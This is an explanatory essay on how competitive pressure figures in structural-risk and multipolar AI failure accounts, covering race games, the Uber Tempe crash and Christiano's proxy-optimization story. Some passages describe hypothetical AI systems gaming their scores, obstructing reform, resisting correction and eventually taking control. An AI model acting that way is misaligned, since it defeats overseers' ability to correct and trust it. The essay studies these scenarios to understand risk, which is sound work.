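# Competitive Pressure in Structural-Risk and Multipolar AI Failure Scenarios, 2019 to 2021

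## The texts, the terms and a simple model of competitive pressure

A firm or state faces competitive pressure when being slower or more careful than its rivals threatens its profit, security or survival. Between 2019 and 2021, a few researchers gave this pressure a large role in their accounts of how advanced technology, especially AI, could lead to catastrophe. The accounts differ considerably in detail, but in each one competition either gives people who mean no harm a reason to take risks or leaves them worse off if they stop.

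These writers inherited a story of AI catastrophe about a single AI system. A laboratory builds it, its abilities soon far exceed those of its makers, and it seizes power before anyone can react. Many readers met this story in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Competition plays only a small part in it. A race with another laboratory may have hurried the makers into skimping on safety, but the rest of the world hardly matters once the system exists. In the later accounts, the catastrophe arises in a world where many firms and states build and use AI. Control may slip away over years, with no villain and no clear moment of takeover. People may even see the danger and carry on, because anyone who stopped alone would fall behind.

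### The six texts

- Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, treat competition as part of the environment that pushes even competent and well-meaning decision-makers into risky choices. Their essay came out on 11 February 2019 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security.
- Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, tells a story in two parts. In the first, competition punishes any state that puts the brakes on AI; in the second, it resembles a filter that favours whatever seeks influence.
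- Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, looks at technologies that reward destructive acts, such as striking before a rival strikes. The paper appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019.
- Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, makes competition the engine of the whole story: pressure to produce pushes out slower producers, including humans, whoever happens to carry out each step. He posted it on LessWrong shortly before 7 April 2021.
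- Christiano (2021), in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, followed on the same forum on 7 April. Here competition stops a country from switching off an automated economy it no longer understands, since stopping alone would mean military irrelevance.
- Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts competition among the reasons why a developer might deploy a dangerous system. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and dated it April 2021.

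These texts break only partly with the older picture. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano says he would expect something closer to that picture if progress were fast enough. Carlsmith regards his report as a version of the same core argument, with less weight on sudden jumps in ability and on one actor dominating the world. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted instead to correct the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, and Bostrom was writing about dangerous inventions of every kind.

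### Terms

An AI system has *intent alignment* when it tries to do what its operator wants. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) compares such a system to a human assistant. Suppose the assistant believes that his employer likes apples and buys her a bag of them, but she prefers oranges. He is still aligned, because he was trying to do what she wanted and was only mistaken about what that was. A competent assistant who knew she preferred oranges but pocketed her change would not be aligned. The definition covers only a system and its operator, so it leaves open whether what the operator wants is good for anyone else.

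A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for a goal. A police chief wants less crime, but she can count only reported crime, which falls when burglars give up and also when victims stop calling. An AI system trained to lower that count may prevent crimes or discourage victims from reporting them. In this field, *outer alignment* means the match between a system's training objective and what people want, which explains the title of Christiano's 2021 story.

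A *multipolar* scenario has many powerful actors or AI systems but no dominant one, while a unipolar scenario has one that dominates. For example, bakers on a high street with six bakeries are in a multipolar market and have to watch one another's prices, unlike a town's only water company, which is in a unipolar one.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A longer takeoff leaves people more time to respond. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano considers takeoffs lasting three months, three years and thirty years, counted from the point where the world starts to look strange, and he centres his story on the three-year case. The speed of takeoff is a separate question from the number of powerful actors. Critch tells both slow and fast stories, all of them multipolar.

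### Two developers, two games

A simple game-theory model with two AI developers, A and B, shows the effect of competitive pressure. Each decides how to release its next system without knowing what the other will do. *Careful* means accepting the *safety cost*, which is giving up some speed, money or performance to keep the system aligned and overseen. *Fast* means not accepting it. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each developer by its own standards, with A's score first.

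| First version | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, known as the *prisoner's dilemma*, both go fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

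The model also illustrates *structural risk*, the subject of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay. Structural risk comes from the incentives and environment actors face, and it would remain if any one actor behaved differently. For example, B would still go fast if a more cautious company replaced A.

The dilemma arises only if both players do better when both are careful than when both rush, and not every race meets that condition. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which each player gets 2 per round if both choose the unsafe option and only 1 if both choose the safe one. Taken one round at a time, this is a *deadlock*, in which both players race and are better off as a pair for doing so. Over the whole game, two players who always choose the safe option can each expect 59 points, while two who never do can each expect 68 points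 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. If the chance of disaster is above about 13 per cent, the second pair would do better to play safe, even though the unsafe option still yields more in every round.

The only change in the second version is that a developer that goes fast alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a rushed system endangers its maker as much as anyone else.

| Second version | B careful | B fast |
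|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A fast** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for care and 2 for speed. If B goes fast, A gets 1 for care and 2 for speed. So A does best by matching what it expects B to do. Mutual care is stable because neither developer gains by abandoning it alone, and mutual haste is stable for the same reason. Game theorists call such a stable combination a *Nash equilibrium*. The prisoner's dilemma has one, and this game, the *assurance game*, has two. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the assurance game to a race between states and calls it a "trust dilemma".

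Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*. In the second version, A's expected payoff from care is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and the payoff from speed is 2 whatever B does. Care is therefore better for A when *p* is above one half, meaning A thinks B is more likely than not to be careful. In the first version, the expected payoff from care is again 1 + 2*p*, but the expected payoff from speed is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Speed is therefore better by 1 at every value of *p*, even if A trusts B completely.

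The prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement because even if the two developers promise each other to be careful, and each believes the other, each still gains by breaking the promise. Any penalty above 1 for going fast makes care the better choice, whatever the other developer does. With a penalty of 2, for example, a lone fast developer's score drops from 4 to 2, and two fast developers each drop from 2 to 0. Enforcement is hard between states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that shared rules for AI would require a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor them, and the political means to punish violators credibly.

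The assurance game needs only the monitoring, or anything else that lets each side see that the other is being careful. Developers in this game already prefer mutual care, so nobody has to threaten them. Each fears being the only careful one, which scores 1 in both tables. *Unilateral restraint*, meaning slowing down or stopping without assurance that rivals will do the same, exposes a developer to that outcome.

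The exact scores matter little, because the ranking of the outcomes is enough to determine which choices are stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses similar tables, with the caution that only the ranking should count. The threshold of one half, however, depends on the scores and would change if they did.

### Incentive and selection

In both games competition works by *incentive*, meaning that actors choose the risky option because it leaves them better off. Competition can also work by *selection*, where actors who refuse the risky option shrink and others replace them. Selection can happen even if no one prefers racing or thinks about rivals.

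A hypothetical market shows the difference. Careful firms start with 90 per cent of the business and grow by 10 per cent a year, while fast firms start with the other 10 per cent and grow by 30 per cent a year. No firm ever changes its policy, and none of the careful firms is tempted to. After fourteen years the fast firms are the larger group, and after twenty-five they hold about 88 per cent of the market. This happens only because the fast firms grow faster, but an observer who saw only the totals might conclude that firms had become less careful.

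The two mechanisms can also favor different behavior. Suppose every current developer cares enough about safety that its scores match the second table. Trust would then be enough to keep them all careful. But the scores reflect what developers want, and customers and investors may want something else. If customers and investors still reward speed, a newcomer that doesn't share the current developers' concern for safety can outgrow them while they continue to trust one another and stay careful. A penalty on speed can counter both mechanisms if it also applies to the newcomer, because it makes the fast option less attractive and slows the growth of any developer that chooses it.

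*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes both mechanisms. Competition could encourage programmers to loosen restraints (incentive), and those willing to abandon safety may be the first to reach superintelligence (selection). Selection can determine who leads without anyone changing their mind. Among the six texts, Bostrom relies mainly on incentive, with rewards strong enough to move "normally motivated actors", and Critch relies mainly on selection. Carlsmith combines the two in a loop. When one developer accepts more risk to gain or keep a lead, its competitors have reason to do the same, and the pressure grows until each has either raised its tolerance for risk or dropped out.

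## Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019: risk that comes from incentives

In early 2019, most people who wrote about AI risk sorted it into two kinds. *Misuse* meant using AI to do harm, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. *Accident* meant that a system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both categories were useful but left out a great deal.

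Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that viewing AI risk as either misuse or accident directs attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The usual remedies, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits, also act on that step. The chain is often much longer. Suppose an engineer releases a faulty system because her manager set a deadline, and the manager set it because a rival was about to launch. A policy could act on the engineer, the deadline or the race, but someone who looks only at the last step will consider only the engineer.

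Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of structural risk also provides a way to test for it, by considering how much the risk would fall if one agent behaved differently. Misuse risk should fall considerably if a malicious person had other motives or no access to the technology, and accident risk should fall considerably if an engineer were more patient, competent or cautious. Structural risk would barely change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

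Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War, which Europe's railways helped to bring about, on one prominent interpretation. Train schedules interlocked so tightly that a state had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. A government that only wanted to defend itself could hardly call up a few divisions and wait, and its neighbours had little time to find out what it intended. The railways worked as intended, and nobody misused them. Historians and political scientists still argue over how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example illustrates what a structural cause would be but is weak evidence that such causes start wars.

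### Two directions of cause

AI can change the structure in which people compete, and this can cause harm even if nothing malfunctions and nobody means harm. The best-developed worry of this kind in 2019 was that AI might help one state find and destroy another's nuclear missiles, which would give even a defensive state reason to strike early. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also point to cyber operations, where many analysts expect AI to help attackers more than defenders. States already feel pressure to break into one another's networks before a crisis starts, and a stronger offence would add to that pressure. Their economic examples are monopoly, if AI favours large companies through increasing returns to scale, and labour displacement, if AI makes it more attractive to replace workers with machines.

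Competition plays different roles in these examples. A state that stays out of its rivals' networks may be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. An employer who keeps his staff while rivals automate bears higher costs and barely changes total employment, so labour displacement easily meets the one-agent test. Monopoly is the exception because its harm grows as rivals disappear and competitive pressure falls, so "structure" covers more than racing.

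Structure can also affect AI, when existing incentives lead people to build or use it dangerously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, on autonomous weapons. Like a player in the assurance game, he thought the United States would pursue them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example in this direction is a traffic death, which they argue looks at first like a technical failure but resulted from career and market pressures.

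### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport crashes. The NTSB adopted it nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their essay, so they had to rely on earlier findings and press coverage.

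The car was a Volvo with two separate systems that could brake in an emergency. Volvo had installed one at the factory, and the other was part of Uber's automated driving system, which was in control that night. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
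| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | The classification returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 | The system classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, too close to steer round; a one-second pause on braking begins |
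| 0.2 | 41 | The pause ends; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator takes the wheel |

The system had more than four seconds to predict a collision and did not, for two reasons. Whenever the software changed its classification of the object, it dropped its record of where the object had been, so it could not work out that Herzberg was moving across the road. Uber also had not designed the system to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although it did train its operators for that.

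Uber had programmed the one-second pause deliberately. It told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and gave the operator a chance to act. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

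Even without the pause, Uber's system would have recognised the emergency too late to stop the car before it hit Herzberg. She was about 22 metres away at that point, and the system limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop. Braking without the pause could still have reduced the speed of the impact, which might have made it less harmful.

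Volvo's automatic brake had a better chance of avoiding Herzberg. Volvo simulated twenty versions of her movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her without the driver's help in seventeen of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But Uber switched Volvo's system off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Both companies said the reason was that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

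That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing causes that it traced to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and a lack of safeguards against *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's light supervision of testing also contributed.

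### Did pressure disable the brakes?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that Uber's engineers turned off the emergency brake because oversensitive braking might make the car look bad next to its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit because of its poor market prospects. On this reading, career and market pressure led the engineers to make a dangerous trade-off.

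The NTSB's evidence supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe on one point, that the car detected Herzberg early and people had decided in advance to hold the brakes back. But the phrase "the emergency brake" merges two decisions with different stated reasons. The brake that would probably have saved Herzberg was Volvo's, and the stated reason for disabling it was technical. Uber's worry about false alarms applied to its own system. That worry fits a wish to look good, since a car that often brakes hard makes a poor impression, but it also fits a wish to be safe. In the eighteen months before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The investigators do not say whether sudden braking played a part in any of these, but an engineer could easily have had them in mind.

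None of the NTSB's nineteen findings mentions a competitor, a chief executive or a demonstration, so the evidence for those comes from journalists. Business Insider reported, based on employees and internal documents, that Uber disabled emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April 2018, which staff called "Dara's ride". According to a summary of that reporting on the news site HITB, a November 2017 document gave engineers a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and two days later they were told by email that the car would no longer make emergency decisions such as braking hard. The NTSB's preliminary findings, as quoted by Automotive Fleet, described the purpose as being to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", which is consistent with wanting to impress Khosrowshahi but also with other motives.

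The evidence for career pressure is fairly good, though much of it comes from anonymous employees. The evidence for market pressure is weaker, and links it to the brakes only indirectly, through an executive's reported doubts about whether the unit was worth keeping.

Another Uber decision, to remove the second person from its test cars, may be better evidence for Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Until autumn 2017, each car carried one person to watch the road and another to record what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which it told the NTSB allowed it to put more test cars on the road. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the change doubled the miles Uber could log with two drivers, and a safety driver emailed the head of the unit with concerns. Uber plainly gained speed by giving up a safeguard. A commentary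 on the case, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, also finds the primary fault in the arrangements for safety drivers and treats the software as secondary. However, Uber's desire for more miles doesn't prove that it was responding to a rival.

The result of the one-agent test depends on who counts as the agent. The first candidate is the operator. Another person in her seat might well have braked in time that night. But in the year before the crash Uber caught eighteen operators breaking its phone rule, though it seldom checked, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. People are very poor at watching for a machine's rare failures, so over many months of testing another operator would quite likely have been looking at a phone at the wrong moment. Replacing her would have changed little, which is what the test requires of a structural cause. The structure here, though,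 is Uber's own way of working plus the limits of human attention, and both can exist without competition.

If Uber is the agent, the crash largely fails the test, because Uber made its cars much safer by changing its own behaviour, without waiting for a law or an agreement with its rivals. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car and removed the one-second pause. It also moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority, so that Volvo's brake could stay on. This took less than nine months, which suggests that the technical conflict was more an inconvenience than an obstacle. When Uber reran the crash in simulation with its newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and missed the pedestrian.

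Uber kept its cars off public roads for nine months, and when it returned it limited itself to a one-mile loop at 25 mph, having previously tested at up to 45 mph. If other developers didn't slow down, Uber's caution put it at the kind of disadvantage that makes unilateral restraint hard to sustain. Showing that competition caused the danger would require comparing Uber with other developers in the same market, and the NTSB investigated only Uber. It did note that 62 developers had permits to test in California while only 16 had sent the federal regulator a voluntary safety assessment. Nobody was making these companies be careful, but we can't tell from this how careful they were.

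Zwetsloot and Dafoe expected the biggest domestic obstacle to be regulators without enough resources or competence. In the NTSB's account, the federal road safety agency seems more unwilling than unable to regulate. It had published twelve areas that a safety assessment should cover, but it chose not to require or evaluate the assessments. Arizona did not require an application from developers who tested with a person in the car.

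### A perspective or a category?

By 2022 people were using "structural risk" inconsistently, and Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) tried to clarify the term in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They propose that structure is primarily a perspective, which involves asking how incentives make harmful actions more likely, even among competent people with good intentions. One can ask this about any risk, including one that already counts as an accident or as misuse. Their example is the Uber crash, though they mistakenly describe the victim as a passenger. They write that the crash could pass for an accident, since the engineers showed some incompetence, but that it also had structural causes.

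If every risk can have structural causes, asking what share of AI risk is structural makes no sense. People setting priorities can still ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, or how much that risk would shrink if the incentives changed. Clarke and Whittlestone do allow that some cases involve neither malice nor incompetence, such as Christiano's stories of slow loss of control.

Clarke later doubted his own scheme, writing in reply to a commenter that it "mostly just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of the three. One could call a case structural if it was "mostly" about incentives, but he couldn't say what "mostly" would mean. This is a fair objection to sorting cases by type, but it doesn't undermine the one-agent test, which doesn't require anybody to assign a case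 to one heading. One could ask what a different operator or a different company would have changed in Tempe without first deciding what kind of risk the crash was.

### Is negligence under pressure an accident?

Krueger (2023) criticized the older pair of terms more sharply in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. David Krueger, an AI researcher, expects developers to deploy dangerous systems recklessly because they get the benefits while much of the harm falls on others. "Accident" makes this sound unforeseeable, although many of those involved should have known better and some almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests that someone intends the destruction, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He argues that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal gain. He considers the large majority of existential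 risk from AI to be structural and compares it to climate change. Clarke and Whittlestone would call that a claim about shares of risk, which makes sense only if structural risk is a category after all. Krueger recommends their post as a primer.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, understood the words in almost the opposite way. He replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. When a company releases a product and people call the resulting harm an "accident", they ask why the company didn't deal with the problem. "Structural" suggests to him that the fault lay in the structure and that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point about rhetoric, but still thought "structural" was often the better description, since otherwise people conclude that developers simply need to take more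 care and overlook the incentives that will push them to take less.

Part of this disagreement is about what the word "accident" means. John Wentworth, another commenter, associates industrial accidents with painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, used the word as Krueger does. In a statement attached to the Tempe report, he wrote that the crash "was not an accident" because it was predictable and avoidable. Steven Byrnes, who also replied to Krueger, wanted to keep some word for cases where an AI does what its designers never wanted, however negligent they were. The distinction matters for newcomers, who tend to assume that any talk of AI catastrophe is about villains. But Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. For example, if two countries fight a war with AI on both sides and humanity dies in the crossfire, each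 system may have done roughly what its owners asked.

A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists five legal categories of responsibility for harm: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and accident. Uber's own training covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email warning top management about frequent accidents involving the cars. This points to negligence or recklessness by Uber's managers, depending on who knew what.

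But a scale of blame measures what a person knew and wanted, not the pressure she was under. An engineer who disables a brake to protect her job can be negligent even if her replacement would have done the same. Shah is right that talk of structure can become an excuse, but blame alone won't stop the next case, as Krueger rightly points out. They are answering different questions about the same event, and a sensible inquiry would ask both.

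### What a third box leaves out

Later documents have kept the term "structural risk" and mostly treated it as a category. In 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, with Shah as first author and Dafoe as a co-author. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work. The paper divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. It defines structural risks as harms from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems that no change to a single person or system would have prevented, which preserves the one-agent test.

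The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy, while loss of control over AI falls under malfunctions.

Suppose a laboratory cuts short its safety tests to launch before a competitor, and the system it releases later escapes its control. DeepMind's scheme would class this as misalignment, and the international report would class it as a malfunction. Both labels are accurate, but they lead a reader to look for better tests, when the laboratory already had tests that it chose not to finish. It made that choice because of the rival's launch date, which falls under a separate category that the reader has no reason to consult. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the same complaint about the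 categories of accident and misuse in 2019, and adding a third category does not resolve it. The third category tends to be left with harms that have no obvious culprit or malfunction, such as job losses, while readers overlook how competition contributes to all the others.

DeepMind has a practical reason for its choice. A technical paper deals with what a developer can do to its own systems, and that is not enough to remove a structural risk. But a single developer can add to one, because its release dates are among the things its rivals feel they have to match.

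## Christiano, 2019, Part I: why refusing proxy-optimizing AI means falling behind

Part I of *What failure looks like* is about measurement until late on, when a single sentence introduces competition. Christiano imagines trying to get a man called Bob to vote for a candidate called Alice. A campaigner can try many approaches and keep whichever works, or model Bob's behaviour and search for the words that will move him. Either way, the campaigner soon knows the result. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is different, because the answer depends on whether her victory would help create the kind of society he wants, and nobody can find that out by trying things on Bob.

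### How people lose the ability to steer

The same gap appears in many places. Raising people's reported life satisfaction is easier than helping them live well, and increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their actual control over resources. Such gaps existed long before AI, but Christiano argues that machine learning widens them because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well, which helps most with goals that can be measured. Institutions that already favour measurable goals then get much better tools for pursuing them.

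One commenter asked why AI would make an old problem worse, since a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals. Christiano agreed that nothing about AI makes the problem inevitable. He was describing machine learning as people mostly practise it, which is to try things and do more of what works. Part I's forecast therefore depends on those methods, and it would fail if someone found a good way to train systems on goals that nobody can score quickly.

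In the next stage, the proxies stop tracking what they were meant to measure. Companies use profit to measure how well they serve consumers, and eventually most profit comes from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors try to use their growing wealth to change the world, but their advisers only convince them that they have succeeded. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, while voters lose the ability to tell whether those problems remain.

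People can produce this kind of drift without any AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives the example of CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and which affects officers' pay and promotion. In New York, reported crime in one year was down 80 per cent, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 per cent. Officers had under-reported crimes and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders. Clarke thinks CompStat may have left cities less safe than they would have been without it, though he notes that its effect is hard to isolate because police introduced other successful measures alongside it.

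In Christiano's story, as with CompStat, people notice the problem and respond by picking a better measure or banning a particular trick, which works for a while. But as the economy grows more complicated, choosing the next fix becomes too hard for unaided people, so they leave that to trial and error as well. Suppose a government trains an AI system to write consumer-protection rules and judges it by how few complaints come in. The system could score well by writing rules that make complaining difficult, and the government would then have to fix that system too. Eventually, millions of systems obstruct any large reform because it would lower their scores.

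Clarke and Rohin Shah disagreed about how soon repair would become too hard. Clarke pointed out that outsiders eventually caught the CompStat tampering because human institutions are fairly easy to inspect, whereas machine-learning systems are not. Shah replied that these systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual staff with AI might leave an institution about as legible as before. He conceded that a single system replacing a whole institution could be harder to understand, but expected that to happen only after it was too late to prevent the failure. Clarke accepted much of this but suspected that competition would push organisations away from one-for-one replacement if a less legible arrangement performed better.

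Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a while as human reasoning slowly stops mattering, and educated people disagree about whether the AI systems' implicit aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. In the comments, he admitted that the post makes this phase look longer than he expected it to be. He thought machines might take control outright perhaps a year or so later, and he focused on the earlier phase because people could still change the outcome then.

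### The sentence about braking

Some states may see the danger and "put on the brakes", but Christiano writes that "they will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". The story depends on this claim, because otherwise a cautious country could keep people in charge at home and show everyone else that it was possible. The claim holds only if proxy-optimizing AI gives its users a large advantage, the advantage builds up quickly, rivals carry on using it, and a state cannot survive being behind.

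How quickly a country falls behind depends on the gap in growth rates. In a hypothetical case, two countries start with equal economies, and the one that holds back on AI grows by 2 per cent a year. If its rival grows by 5 per cent, the rival takes about twenty-four years to become twice as large, which leaves plenty of time to reconsider. If the rival grows by 30 per cent, it takes less than three years. Falling behind "rapidly" therefore depends on AI producing growth far outside the range that rich countries are used to.

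The advantage also has to be real, and Part I is somewhat inconsistent on this point. If AI-run companies increasingly profit by deceiving their customers, and wealth on paper no longer means control over resources, then the rivals' figures overstate their strength. Christiano half acknowledges this when he adds that appearing prosperous is one of the goals the system optimizes for. A country that braked might then look poorer than its neighbours without being much weaker, and its voters might give up on braking anyway. Some abilities, however, are both measurable and real. Engineers can test whether a missile hits its target, so trial and error should produce good missiles even in a society that has lost track of its own welfare. The claim that a country that brakes will fall behind is therefore easier to defend for military strength than for economic strength.

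The phrase "some states" implies that their rivals carry on. If all the large states slowed down together, none would fall behind. Christiano's sentence is about unilateral restraint and does not address whether states could agree on something better.

Whether a state can survive being behind is the hardest of the four to settle. In an earlier podcast interview, Christiano said that competitive pressure to develop AI was, in some sense, "the only reason there's a problem". He asked his interviewer to imagine that all property was perfectly secure. A cautious person could then take some land and resources and develop AI as slowly as she liked, whatever her neighbours did. In the real world she can't, partly because others might attack her, but also because most resources are still unclaimed and go to whoever reaches them first. A country ten years ahead in technology would expand into space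 first and end up with more of it, without fighting anyone.

He then qualified the remark by saying that most people want nicer things next year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even if nobody forced them to hurry. He guessed that without competition the problem might be a third as large. That is a rough figure given in conversation, but it suggests he attributed most of the problem to competition and the rest to impatience.

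His point about unclaimed resources also shows that a state can lose in two ways. It may be unable to defend itself, or it may remain safe while its share of the world shrinks. The first is uncertain, because a poor country with nuclear weapons can deter a much richer one today. Christiano gives no reason why that would change, though it could if AI were able to find and destroy hidden missiles, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried. Part I's argument requires only the second, because if the cautious country survives but has little influence, AI systems pursuing proxies still determine most of what happens.

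### Would people repair the drift?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written with Bostrom about AI, doubted that a world halfway out of control could last. If people still had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as social media that manipulates users for clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, they would keep losing control until they had almost none. He could imagine AI systems taking over in some countries and not others, but he generally expected one extreme or the other.

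Another commenter pointed out that a system that is only somewhat aligned may aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so people would have to be able to check its answers. If they could check answers that well, supervising AI would have been fairly easy already. Competition adds another difficulty, because a company that uses its best systems for repair is not using them to win customers. Like other safety measures, repair puts the company at a disadvantage, and Shulman's "immediately" is plausible only where that disadvantage is small or the harm is obvious.

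Christiano was closer to Shulman than the post suggests. His median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought the most likely outcome was a near miss, such as the one Part I describes. In a near miss, people would have prevented the crudest failures, such as systems that kill people or tamper with their own sensors, and would have built AI that helped defend them.

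Shah had his own reason to expect people to solve the problem by default. Part I seems to assume that human reasoning stays as weak as it is now, but AI could strengthen it, and people would naturally build AI to do so. But better reasoning is hard to measure. Christiano lists helping someone find out what is true as a hard-to-measure goal and contrasts it with persuasion, and a company that trains an assistant on users' approval may get persuasion instead. Christiano later agreed that the difficulty of measurement could keep AI from helping much with problems that lack quick feedback, such as improving government, but he regarded this as a missed opportunity, not a catastrophe in itself.

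In a 2020 post, Clarke names five mechanisms that might make the drift irreversible. One is competition, because an actor that gives up AI falls behind in profit or elections. Influential people who benefit may also capture regulators, and others may be genuinely unsure whether anything is wrong. Society may come to depend on AI and lose the skills to manage without it. Finally, the AI systems may resist correction because it would lower their scores.

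His best precedent for the competitive mechanism is the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe gained by trading land for guns and metal tools. In the Musket Wars, tribes with guns devastated those without, so refusing to trade could be fatal, which is consistent with Christiano's sentence. But the trade weakened the tribes as a group. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 of today's New Zealand dollars, and as more settlers arrived, the British turned to breaking agreements, confiscation and war. British and Māori goals had at first been compatible enough that about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi.

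The spread of farming is a slower case. On one disputed reading of the evidence, early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people, and larger groups displaced smaller ones. The farmers' descendants could not easily go back, because hunting and gathering would not have fed them all and they had lost many of the skills. In both cases, groups that held out suffered for it. But Clarke was looking for examples of lock-in, and he leaves the search for cases where these mechanisms did not produce it to future work. Without those cases, we can't say how often a group that refuses a powerful technology survives.

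A later commenter argued that of Clarke's five mechanisms, only resistance by the AI systems would make the damage permanent. The commenter thought dependence on AI was harmless as long as people could still correct it, as YouTube did when it changed recommendations it had first designed to maximise clicks. The commenter also didn't see why competition between people should be a worse obstacle in several centuries than it is now. Christiano replied that he too thought of the catastrophic versions of Part I as a form of power-seeking by misaligned AI, which was the main thing that would lock the problem in. This makes Part I depend on the influence-seeking systems of Part II. The farming example suggests the commenter may have slightly overstated the case, because competition and dependence kept people farming for thousands of years without anything resisting correction. But farmers could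 still decide how to farm, and eventually did it much better.

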